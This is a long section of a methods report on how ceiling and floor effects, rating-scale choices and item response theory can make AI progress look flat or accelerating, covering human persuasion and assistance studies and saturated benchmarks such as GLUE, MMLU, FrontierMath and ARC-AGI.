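On a scale from 0 to 100, a difference in spread alone can make one model look better than another. Suppose two models both produce a latent mean of 105, one with a standard deviation of 20 and the other with 10. Their observed averages are 94.3 and 98.0, so the second looks 3.7 points better even though the latent means are equal. A third model with a latent mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 20 averages 96.0, so it ranks below the second despite being more persuasive.

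*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) showed that the same errors arise with rating scales such as 1 to 5, where the numbers give only the order of the answers. Treating such answers as ordinary numbers produced false alarms, missed effects and reversed rankings, and averaging several questions did not help. Liddell and Kruschke also searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert", the name for this kind of scale, and found that every article that analysed ordered answers had treated them as ordinary numbers.

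Šimkovic and Träuble distinguish between a ceiling that makes a result noisier and one that makes it wrong. If the confidence interval widens, the reader can at least see that the result is uncertain. But in some of their simulations, the interval narrowed around zero as the floor or ceiling got worse. Equivalence tests then tended to indicate that the groups were the same, and a common Bayesian test always ended up favouring "no difference". Researchers who find a plateau in human data therefore need to check for ceilings before running an equivalence test.

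### Repairs and what they assume

Censored regression, also called Tobit regression, treats an answer at the top as "100 or more". It assumes that the latent answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and finds the values that make the data most likely. An answer y below 100 counts through the height of the normal curve at y. An answer of 100 counts through the probability of a latent answer that high, which is

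1 − Φ((100 − μ) ÷ σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the fifth generation, the analyst sees the lower 31% of a bell curve and knows that 69% lies above 100. The bell curve that fits both facts has a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 20.

In the 2008 simulations, this method recovered the true growth of 5 points under every cap, but this was a best case because Wang and colleagues generated the data from the same kind of model that they fitted. With real data, nobody can check whether the part of the curve above 100 is normal. The further the mean is above the top of the scale, the more the estimate depends on that assumption and on a few low answers. For the sixth generation, the estimate of 120 depends entirely on the 16% of people who marked less than 100.

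Tobit regression also assumes that people at the top of the scale could have scored higher on a longer one. Wang and colleagues distinguish ceilings from asymptotes, where the highest score is the most that people can really do. Someone who marks 100 for "seat belts save lives" may simply agree completely. If most of the people at the top are like that, Tobit regression will report growth that never happened. A second outcome that keeps rising, such as how much they donate or whether they sign up to volunteer, would be evidence that their agreement could still increase.

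For scales with a few ordered answers, Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered probit models. These also assume a normal latent variable, but they use a series of thresholds to divide it into answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, a person answers 5 if their latent value lies between the fourth and fifth thresholds. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the steps from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7 can differ in size. It can also give each group its own spread. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial on fitting such models with free software.

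An ordered probit comparison assumes that both groups use the same thresholds. That is reasonable when researchers assign people to AI models at random in the same month. It is much less reasonable when the groups are several years apart, because a change in people's standards would move the thresholds, and the shift would appear in the estimate as a smaller effect.

The simplest repair is to divide the gain by the headroom:

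(score after − score before) ÷ (100 − score before)

This measure assumes that a persuader closes the same fraction of the remaining distance for everyone. A model that moves someone from 40 to 70 has closed half the distance to 100, so it should move someone at 80 to 90. If people respond this way, the measure makes groups with different starting points comparable.

In the worked example, people don't respond that way. Dividing each observed gain by the headroom that remained before it gives 29%, 36%, 43%, 50% and 58%. The adjusted gains nearly double even though every latent step is 10 points. A researcher who made this adjustment to avoid a false plateau would see a false acceleration instead.

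Near the top, the measure also becomes unstable for individuals. Someone who goes from 98 to 100 has gained 100% of the headroom, and someone who slips from 98 to 94 has lost 200%, though both changes may only reflect a slightly different placement of a slider. For someone who starts at 100, the formula divides by zero. It is safer to calculate the ratio from group averages and to report it alongside the gain in points.

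None of these methods can rank the people at the top. Choi (2026) points out in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* that people with perfect scores give identical data, so no model can tell them apart. When Choi reanalysed results from a law school admission test, perfect scorers came out at 67%, 75% or 100% of full mastery, depending on the estimation method. A repaired group average relies on data from the people below the top, so if hardly anyone is below it, the only remedy is a harder question.

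### A ceiling that doesn't explain the result

Many answers at the top of the scale don't prove that a ceiling caused the flat result. In 2008, the psychologist Simone Schnall reported that people judged moral wrongs less harshly after reading words about cleanliness. A later replication found no difference, and Schnall pointed out that far more people had given the most extreme rating in the replication. Other researchers reanalysed the data with several methods and disagreed about how to measure the ceiling's effect.

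Šimkovic and Träuble simulated ratings with the effect from the original study and pushed them towards the top of the scale, as in the replication. They concluded that the ceiling was highly unlikely to have hidden an effect of that size. Researchers can do the same in AI studies by applying the gain they expected from the new model to the latent distribution that fits the old model's answers, capping the results and checking whether the study would have detected the gain.

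Ashkinaze and colleagues had to decide whether their questions had caused a weak result. In their first experiment, on science funding, writing a story with the AI barely changed people's policy attitudes. The effect was 0.16 standard deviations compared with reading an expert's story and a non-significant 0.10 compared with writing about something unrelated. For the second experiment, on satellite security, they switched to seven sliders from 0 to 100 to reduce ceiling effects, and the effects rose to 0.54 and 0.67.

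The sliders may not explain the gap, because the topic had changed as well. Ceiling effects did not appear to explain it either when the researchers tested for them. They think people already had more settled views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In this report's terms, that is a human-side limit. The explanation remains uncertain because they did not vary how settled people's views were, but a longer scale alone would probably not have fixed the first experiment.

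### Ceilings that these checks miss

A scale can lose information even when almost no one chooses the top answer. Suppose "agree" is the fourth of five answers and covers latent values from 55 to 85. If participants' latent values vary little, with a standard deviation of 5, a rise in the latent mean from 66 to 74 moves the average rating only from 3.99 to 4.01. At most 1.4% of people choose "strongly agree", so the scale seems to have plenty of room, but the warning sign is that nearly everyone gives the same answer.

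Some people also avoid extreme answers. If everyone in the worked example treated 90 as the highest reasonable rating, 93% of the answers to the sixth model would be exactly 90 and none would be 100. Checking only for answers of 100 would miss this ceiling, and a Tobit model with the limit at 100 would treat every 90 as an exact measurement. A histogram would show the spike at 90, but if each person had a different maximum, the answers would thin out gradually towards the top instead. Asking for each person's opinion on the same scale before the conversation helps a little, because it shows how far along the scale they were willing to go then.

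A ceiling is hardest to detect when the question measures a weaker attitude than the one of interest. Researchers may ask whether people support a policy when they want to know whether people would vote on it. Support can level off at 70, with answers well spread out and few at the top, while newer models still persuade more of the supporters to vote. No analysis of the support question can reveal this, because it doesn't measure willingness to vote.

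Ashkinaze and colleagues worried that the two attitude questions in their first experiment might have missed a dimension that the AI had changed. In the second, they asked separately about the importance of satellite security, about spending on it, and about willingness to vote against politicians who would cut that spending, and answers to all three changed. Statistical models of individual questions can help researchers choose harder ones, but someone has to think of those questions first.

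### Floors

A floor effect can make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose the latent mean in the worked example instead rises in equal steps from −20 to 30, and nobody can mark less than 0. The observed averages are then 1.7, 4.0, 8.0, 14.0, 21.7 and 30.6, so the gains grow from 2.3 points to 8.9. Someone who tested only the first two models would see an effect close to zero and might conclude that the AI was no use.

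The same checks and repairs work for a floor, with the directions reversed. The spike is at the lowest answer, the skew is positive, and the upper quantiles move while the lower ones don't. Tobit regression treats an answer of 0 as "0 or less".

Opinion scales have a floor as well as a ceiling, and on a divisive policy many people may answer at each end. A strong opponent who marks 0 before and after the conversation may have become more opposed, but there is no lower score to mark. The average then includes the people who were persuaded but leaves out some of the backlash, which makes the model look more persuasive than it was.

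## Find where the instrument can still measure, with item response theory

Counting top answers shows whether a question has hit its ceiling, but not how hard the next question should be. The count can also miss that a test has stopped separating strong performers from very strong ones when few of them get a perfect score. Item response theory (IRT) helps with both problems by placing the questions and the people who answer them on one latent scale. Designers of the GRE and other standardised exams use it to choose questions.

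### One curve for each item

An item is anything a respondent can pass or fail, such as an exam question, a task in an assistance trial or a statement to agree with. The two-parameter logistic model gives the probability of passing as

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the respondent's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A respondent whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. Discrimination is how steeply the curve rises around that point. If a is 1.5, someone one unit above the difficulty passes 82% of the time and someone one unit below passes 18%. If a is 0.3, they pass 57% and 43% of the time, so the item hardly tells them apart.

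Software estimates all three quantities together from a table of who passed what. The scale has no natural zero, so researchers usually set the average ability of the original respondents to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

You learn little from an answer that you could have predicted. An item's information about ability is

a² × P × (1 − P)

which is highest when P is 0.5 and close to zero when the respondent is almost certain to pass or fail. Test information is the sum over all items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is approximately 1 ÷ √(test information).

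### A test of fifty items

Suppose an assistance trial uses 50 items, all with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5. At ability 0, the information is 50 × 1.5² × 0.25 = 28.1, so the standard error is 0.19. At ability 3, respondents pass 98.9% of items, the information falls to 1.2 and the standard error rises to 0.90.

| Ability | Expected score out of 50 | Standard error | Standard error with ten items added at difficulty 3 |
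|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 40.9 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 47.6 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 49.5 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 49.9 | 1.90 | 0.52 |

On the original items, the expected scores at abilities 3 and 4 differ by less than one percentage point. On the ten added items, they differ by 32 points, because someone at ability 3 passes five of the ten and someone at ability 4 passes about eight. It would take 230 added items of difficulty 0 to get the same precision at ability 3.

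Researchers can apply this to a flat curve by plotting the standard error against ability and marking where the users of each AI generation fall. If the users are near ability 0, the test could have shown a further gain, but if they are near 3, the flat result may reflect only the choice of items.

Hard items help only if they also discriminate between ability levels. Ten items at difficulty 3 with a discrimination of 0.3 would lower the standard error at ability 3 only from 0.90 to 0.83. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted the two-parameter model to AI models' answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. The high school mathematics questions were much harder than the government and politics questions, but their average discrimination was 0.16, compared with 1.93 for government and politics.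 An item with a discrimination of 1.93 gives about 150 times as much information at its peak as one with 0.16. In mathematics, 121 of the 270 items had a discrimination of zero, so they gave no information about ability.

If all items discriminate equally, as in the Rasch model, the total score contains all the information the answers give about ability. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Models* lists this among the reasons for the Rasch model's special status. Rescoring a saturated test with such a model therefore can't fix the saturation, because two respondents with the same total get the same ability estimate. Only different items can separate them.

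### Slips near the top

Averaging over many people in a trial compensates for imprecise individual scores. If 1,000 people at ability 3 and 1,000 people at ability 4 took the 50-item test, their average scores would be 98.9% and 99.8%, and the study would easily detect the gap. But the estimated size of the gap in ability would depend on the last percentage point of the curve, where careless mistakes matter.

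The four-parameter model allows for such mistakes:

P = c + (d − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The lower asymptote, c, is the chance that a very weak respondent passes, for example by guessing. The upper asymptote, d, is the highest pass rate a respondent of any ability can reach. It falls below 1 when respondents make careless mistakes, the question is ambiguous, or the answer key is wrong.

Suppose people slip on one in every hundred items that they would otherwise have passed. If the analysis assumes that d, the probability that a very able person passes an item, is 1, respondents at ability 3 are estimated at 2.6 and those at ability 4 at 2.9. A gain of one unit shrinks to 0.35, and recruiting more people doesn't correct this. Setting d to 0.99 removes the bias, but the standard error for one person at ability 4 rises from 1.9 to 4.3.

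### Who or what is on the scale

In an exam, it is clear who the respondent is. When an AI acts through people, the answer depends on the type of study.

| Study | What θ measures | Items | Judges | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion experiment | The participant's attitude | Statements to agree with | None | Moves the attitude |
| Assistance trial | The participant's ability at the task, with or without the AI | Tasks | Graders, unless scoring is automatic | Raises the ability or makes some tasks easier |
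| Rating study | The quality of an answer | Criteria such as accuracy or clarity | The people who rate it | Writes the answer |

In persuasion experiments and assistance trials, the AI's contribution is a treatment effect in latent units, the average difference in θ between people who used it and people who did not. The AI itself has no position on the scale.

In a persuasion experiment, a statement's difficulty is how strongly someone must favour a policy before they accept the statement. Suppose "I support this policy" has a difficulty of −1, "I would write to my representative about it" has a difficulty of 3, and both have a discrimination of 1.5. If three generations of AI bring participants to attitudes of 2, 3 and 4, then 98.9%, 99.8% and 99.9% of them would agree with the first statement, and 18%, 50% and 82% would agree with the second.

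For assistance, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* gives a worked model. In the study, 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, three alone and then nine with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The log-odds of a correct answer are

- alone: θ − β
- with the AI: κ − (β + γ)

where θ is the person's ability alone, κ is their ability with the AI, β is the question's difficulty and γ is the change in difficulty when people have the AI. Because the same questions appear in both conditions, the researchers can compare a person's two abilities on one scale.

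GPT-4o alone answered 71% of the questions correctly, and Llama alone answered 39%. Working with people, GPT-4o raised accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. The 32-point gap between the models shrank to about six points between the people using them. A study like this can therefore show a nearly flat curve between models that differ greatly on a benchmark, partly because multiple-choice questions leave limited room for improvement.

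When many people use the same AI, their answers also provide less independent information than their number suggests. IRT assumes that respondents' answers to an item are independent once their abilities and the item's difficulty are known. If the AI gives a wrong answer to a task and 300 participants copy it, those 300 failures are closer to one independent failure. The analysis needs a term for how well each AI handles each task, which an extended version of the synergy model includes.

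### Rating scales

Many human studies use ratings instead of passes and failures. For these, the graded response model, which the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima introduced, gives each boundary between neighbouring answers its own curve:

P(answer k or higher) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b_k)))

The probability of answering exactly 4 is the probability of answering 4 or higher minus the probability of answering 5. The ordered probit model from the previous section works the same way but uses a normal curve.

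Extra answer options widen the range in which an item is informative. For example, a yes-or-no item at difficulty 0 and a five-point item with boundaries at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, both with a discrimination of 1.5, give similar information at θ = 0 (0.56 and 0.70). At θ = 2, the yes-or-no item gives 0.10 and the five-point item 0.51. At θ = 4, they give 0.006 and 0.05, so neither is much use. A slider with a hundred steps is also of little use at high θ if its top step is easy to reach.

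### Strict and lenient judges

When judges rate an AI's answers, their strictness affects the scores. The many-facet Rasch model separates it from quality. It gives the log-odds of a judge choosing rating k over rating k − 1 as

θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

where θ is the quality of the answer, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, ρ is the judge's severity and τ_k is the threshold between the two ratings.

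Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied this model to 6,312 sets of ratings that 15 people gave to news summaries on 7-point scales. The summaries came from 19 sources, including AI models, human writers and the first three sentences of the article. Most of the raters gave many 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI models, but after the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. The new ranking is weakened by the fact that the researchers fitted each source separately, after a joint version proved impossible to estimate. Separate fits share a scale only if something, such as the raters' average severity, stays the same across them.

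A shifting standard is also hard to detect because quality and severity enter the formula only as θ − ρ. If the answers improve by one unit between two years and the judges become stricter by one unit, every rating has the same probability as before. No analysis of those ratings can separate the two changes unless judges in both years rate some of the same answers.

Replacing human judges with AI models doesn't remove the problem. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had AI models rate social media comments for hate speech, using ten questions that thousands of people had already used to rate the same collection. They fixed the comments and questions at their positions on the human scale, so that any remaining difference would be due to the AI raters. Nine leading models all called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. Across 33 models, the more capable ones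 tended to be slower to call a comment hateful (a correlation of 0.52). If a lab upgrades its AI judge whenever it upgrades the system under test, its scores mix changes in the judge's standard with changes in the system's quality.

The thresholds τ_k test the rating scale itself. They should rise from one rating to the next, but the AI raters' thresholds had no consistent order for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The AI raters still agreed closely with one another on violence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), so high agreement doesn't prove that each step on a scale is meaningful.

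*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which fitted the many-facet model separately to human and AI raters of summaries, also reports separation reliability, the share of the variance in the estimates that reflects real differences instead of measurement error. If respondents near ability 3 in the 50-item test truly differ by a standard deviation of 0.5, the reliability is about 0.23, and adding the ten harder items raises it to 0.63.

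### Linking rounds with anchor items

The ability scale has no natural zero. If researchers use new participants and new items in each round of a study and always set the average ability to 0, every round will appear to have the same average. Researchers can put the rounds on the same scale by repeating some items, called anchor items, unchanged in every round.

Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in the first round. In the second round, when participants use a newer AI, the same anchors are estimated at −1.6, −0.6 and 0.4. The anchors have not changed, so the second group must be 0.6 units more able on average. Adding 0.6 to every ability and difficulty from the second round puts both rounds on one scale. If the spread of the anchors' difficulties also differs, the researchers rescale the second round's values before shifting them.

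Linking can also use common respondents. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, divided large benchmarks into sets of at least 100 items, fitted each set separately and aligned the sets through the AI models that had answered all of them. People rarely stay the same between rounds, so human studies usually have to link rounds through shared items or an unchanged AI model.

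An anchor works only if it measures the same thing in every round. Suppose the answer to one of the three anchors was in the newer AI's training data, making that item a further 1.5 units easier. The average shift is now 1.1 instead of 0.6, so every ability estimate in the second round is half a unit too high. An analyst can spot the problem because two anchors moved by 0.6 and the third by 2.1.

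This is an example of differential item functioning, in which an item is harder or easier for one group than for another group of the same ability. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested for it in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, with translated benchmarks and about 100 AI models. They used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages as anchors, then checked whether each remaining item had shifted relative to English. They found that the instability came from particular items rather than whole languages.

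They also compared the order of the items across 11 languages, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For mathematics questions, agreement was 0.54 on difficulty but only 0.19 on discrimination. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so a test that was precise for one group may not be for another. Researchers who use a set of items in a new country, or with people who have become used to chatbots, should estimate the discriminations again.

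In an assistance trial, differential item functioning may be part of the result. An AI may make calculations trivial but leave hands-on steps as hard as before, and a single average boost would hide this difference. If participants already get nearly 100% of the calculations right, the average would look nearly flat even if a later model began to help a little with the hands-on steps. Reporting the change in difficulty for each kind of task avoids this problem.

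### What IRT has found in AI benchmarks

Most recent IRT work on AI treats the models themselves as respondents. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the two-parameter model to 102 language models' answers on six benchmarks. They then tested six other language models at 61 to 94 points during training, choosing each item to give the most information at the model's current estimated ability.

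One of the benchmarks, HellaSwag, tests common sense by asking for the most plausible continuation of a passage. During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 randomly chosen items fluctuated around the same level, but its estimated ability on 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising. The apparent plateau was instrument saturation, and the benchmark already contained the harder items needed to detect it.

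Hofmann and colleagues also separated the effect of IRT scoring from that of item selection. They measured how steadily scores rose during training, with 1 meaning that they always rose. With ten items per test, this measure was 0.47 for accuracy on random items, 0.48 for IRT ability on random items, and 0.76 for IRT ability on adaptively chosen items. With so few items, IRT scoring made almost no difference unless the items were also chosen adaptively.

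Li and colleagues also let the test length vary, stopping when the standard error fell below a set limit. On HellaSwag, 41 of the 5,600 items gave ability estimates that differed from the full test's by 0.157 on average. When they ranked more than 3,000 models by ability instead of accuracy, between 23% and 31% of the models moved more than ten places.

Adaptive testing may be even more useful with people, who tire and can attempt only a few tasks. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a reading test that needs 75 adaptively chosen items to reach a reliability of 0.9, compared with 125 random ones. But an adaptive test is limited to the items in its pool. On a safety benchmark with 4,985 items, adaptive selection from the full set reached a reliability of 0.95 after about 31 items. The researchers also tried selecting from only 1% of the items, and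 found that the variety of the pool mattered as well as the selection method.

Audits of existing benchmarks have found two faults that can flatten a curve: items that separate the top models poorly, and wrong answer keys. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) analysed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and found that they separated the top models poorly. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys using the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items. They fitted each usable item twice, once with the upper asymptote, d, fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to give the official answer, which suggests that the official answer is wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels.

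Errors like these cap scores below 100% and can lower the scores of the best models. About 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, have faults such as a grader that accepts "$7" and rejects "$7.00". Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth of 11 models to second when the faulty items were removed. A human trial with a faulty marking scheme would also penalise the participants whose AI gave the best advice.

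IRT can also straighten the curve, as log-odds did for the novices' success rates. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, describes a finding that ability on the IRT scale rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power.

### Too few respondents

Item difficulties and discriminations are also estimates, and their precision depends on the number of respondents. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in item estimates falls with the square root of the number of respondents, so halving the error takes four times as many. Asking the same AI model a question repeatedly reduces the noise in its answer but does not add a respondent. Jiang et al. (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn about inferences from small sets of models and from sets whose abilities are not normally distributed.

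Human studies have the advantage of being able to calibrate items on hundreds or thousands of people. But the number of AI models is still small, so the trend across models may be based on four or five points even if the items are well calibrated.

The method of recording answers also affects ability estimates. Takayama and Shimizu had two sets of MMLU results for 22 models, one recording the probability that the model gave to the correct option and the other recording whether its answer was right. The right-or-wrong records tended to produce higher ability estimates for the same models. If a study switched methods between model generations, the switch would create an apparent gain or hide a real one.

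### Several abilities on one scale

The models above assume that one ability explains performance on every item. Suppose a trial has 25 tasks that need factual knowledge and 25 that need judgement, all with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5. Across three AI generations, participants' factual ability rises from 2 to 3 to 4, while their judgement ability stays at 0. Putting all 50 tasks on one scale gives estimated abilities of 0.65, 0.71 and 0.73.

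The factual tasks have saturated and the judgement tasks show no gain, but together they look like a plateau in the middle of the scale, where the standard error is only 0.21 and the test appears to be working well. The information curve can't reveal this because it is calculated on the assumption that the test measures a single ability. Fitting the two kinds of task separately would reveal it.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, people's ability when working alone had a correlation of only 0.34 with their ability when working with an AI, and a model with both abilities predicted new answers better than a model with one. But Hofmann and colleagues got worse results from models with several abilities than from models with one ability per benchmark. Each extra ability needs its own items and enough respondents to estimate it.

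The same problem can affect the persuasion example above. Someone who is convinced may still be too busy to write to their representative. Willingness to write then measures spare time as well as attitude, and it may stay flat while persuasion continues.

### Beyond the hardest item

When nearly everyone passes every item, ability estimates depend on the assumed shape of the item curve, as Tobit estimates do. The logistic curve with a discrimination of 1.5 differs from a similar curve based on the normal distribution by at most about one percentage point, so it is hard to tell which fits better with ordinary amounts of data.

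The logistic and normal curves give different results at the top of the scale, however. On the 50-item test, average scores of 98.9% and 99.8% correspond to abilities of 3.0 and 4.0 under the logistic curve, but 2.6 and 3.2 under the normal one. The gain is therefore 1 or 0.6, depending on a choice of curve that the data can barely inform. Someone who passes all 50 items has no finite best estimate of ability, so their result also depends on the estimation method.

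Unsolved items cause a similar problem when researchers reuse a calibrated item set. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all items none of the original models solved receive the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model will quickly reach these items, but the old calibration doesn't rank them by difficulty. They recommend recalibrating regularly with newer models. In an assistance trial, the equivalent is to pilot the tasks with people using the newest AI and keep some tasks that about half of the participants fail.

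## Compare with benchmarks that went flat

Researchers often can't tell whether a plateau was real until a much stronger model arrives. They seldom repeat human studies with that model, because every round needs new participants. Developers run benchmarks on nearly every new model, so the causes of some flat benchmark curves are now known.

### Flat near the top

People scored 87.1 out of 100 on GLUE, a 2018 collection of nine language-understanding tasks. The best model scored 88.4 by mid-2019 and still only about 91 two years later. Largely the same team had meanwhile released SuperGLUE, a harder set. People scored 89.8 on it, and a system built on BERT, a leading model of the time, scored 71.5. Models closed that 18-point gap by January 2021, so they had kept improving while GLUE scores had little room left to rise.

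MMLU, the 57-subject exam, also had a problem with its answer key. GPT-3 scored 44% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, but 14 months later GPT-4o scored only 88.7%. In 2024, researchers rechecked a sample of the questions and estimated that about 6.5% had errors, such as a wrong official answer or two correct options. If a model that knows the subject is marked wrong on all of those questions, its highest possible score is about 93.5%, which puts GPT-4o about 4.8 points from the top instead of 11.3.

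That is a worst case, because a model can still match a faulty key. GSM8K has an even larger share of faulty items, yet the best models score around 97%. The faults distorted comparisons between models more than the scores themselves. In 2025, researchers at MIT found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the older Llama 3.1 405B each made 45 errors on GSM8K, but on a cleaned version Claude made 2 and Llama made 17.

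Programming benchmarks have the same weakness when their automatic tests are too strict. Akhtar and colleagues cite the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software tasks. OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models failed most often had tests that rejected working solutions.

### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its 50 hardest problems form Tier 4. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

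The two scores belong to different versions of the test. Epoch AI once estimated, from second reviews of a random sample, that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems had errors. An AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the corrected version, which addressed errors in 42% of all problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7.

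Before the correction, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38% (18 of the 48 private problems), according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. If the faulty problems were impossible to get right, only about 30 problems were sound, and the model had solved about 60% of those. A forecaster who took the 38% at face value would have thought the model was much further from the ceiling than it was.

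Some of the low early scores were also due to the testing conditions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports in its model notes that Grok 4 scored 2% in a run where 8 of the 48 attempts hit connection errors, most of which counted as wrong answers. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) because they kept running out. In January 2026, it fixed a faulty grader for one problem and found that five model settings had already solved it. In a human study, the connection errors and token limit would count as under-elicitation, and the faulty grader as instrument saturation.

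OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems, so training on the test questions could also inflate the scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. Leakage would produce the opposite pattern, although the difference was not statistically significant.

GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected tier (97.6%), so the next model can gain only one problem, however much better it is. Making the questions too hard can cause the opposite problem, a floor effect. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 problems that no mathematician had solved. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four scored 0%.

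### Flat far below the top

AI scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed flat near the bottom of the scale for years. In the benchmark, which François Chollet published in 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, even though developers had increased training compute enormously. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much compute per puzzle.

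The test was working. People could solve most of the puzzles, and programs that contestants wrote specifically for ARC reached about 20% in 2020 and over 50% in 2024. Those programs served as a positive control, a comparison known to be stronger, and their scores showed that the test could register an improvement. The general-purpose language models were therefore at a capability plateau, hardly improving at the task from one generation to the next.

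The stagnation on ARC-AGI-1 ended because o3 was a reasoning model, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of ARC's public practice puzzles. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI-1 as an example of a stagnated benchmark on which scores began rising again after a breakthrough. Nobody could have predicted the jump from a plot of scores against training compute, because the new method changed what a given amount of training compute could achieve.

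Retesting the same models gives little warning either. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted the problems that only one group of runs solved. Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 solved one such problem, while 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison with web search, solved 14.

### Measuring how flat the top is

Akhtar and colleagues would call ARC-AGI-1 in 2023 stagnated and GLUE in 2021 saturated. To apply the idea to 60 text benchmarks, they compared the best and fifth-best scores on each. If those scores are s₁ and s₅, the calculation is

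- SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ m)
- R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE
- index = e^(−R²)

where m is the effective number of test items. R is the gap between the scores in units of its own noise. If the gap is zero the index is 1, and it falls towards 0 as the gap outgrows the noise. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it. Fourteen of those scored at least 0.9.

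By default, m is the square root of the actual number of items. Akhtar and colleagues chose this because the benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest ones to look unsaturated merely because of their size.

Suppose the best and fifth-best models score 92% and 90% on a benchmark of 10,000 items. The default treats these as 100 items, so the standard error is 4.0 points, R is 0.49 and the index is 0.78. If all 10,000 items count, the standard error is 0.40 points, R is 4.9 and the index is almost zero. The researchers also tried ignoring the number of items, which is the same as setting m to 1.

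| Effective items | Index for 92% and 90% | Index for 52% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 100 (default) | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 (all items) | about 0 | 0.0003 |

The same pair of scores can therefore fall into the highest band or the lowest. When Akhtar and colleagues switched from the default to the full number of items, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, though their order barely changed (rank correlation 0.92). So the index is useful for deciding which benchmarks to inspect first, but a claim like "29 of 60 are highly saturated" depends heavily on the number of items used.

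The usual significance test would also give a different cutoff. Under that test, two scores are indistinguishable if R is below 1.96, and the index at that cutoff is only 0.02. The top five models on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions, have an R of 1.23, so they are indistinguishable by that test, but their index of 0.22 counts as low saturation.

The table's last column points to another problem, which is that the formula doesn't measure the distance to the top of the scale. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so any five models with similar scores are automatically close to it. A two-point gap even gives a higher index around 50% than around 90%, because scores near the middle are noisier. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark that Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnated, gets an index of 0.99 with top scores of about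 79%. Math-500, a set of competition problems, gets 0.92 with top scores of 98.2% to 99.2%. Telling these two cases apart requires looking at the scores as well as the index.

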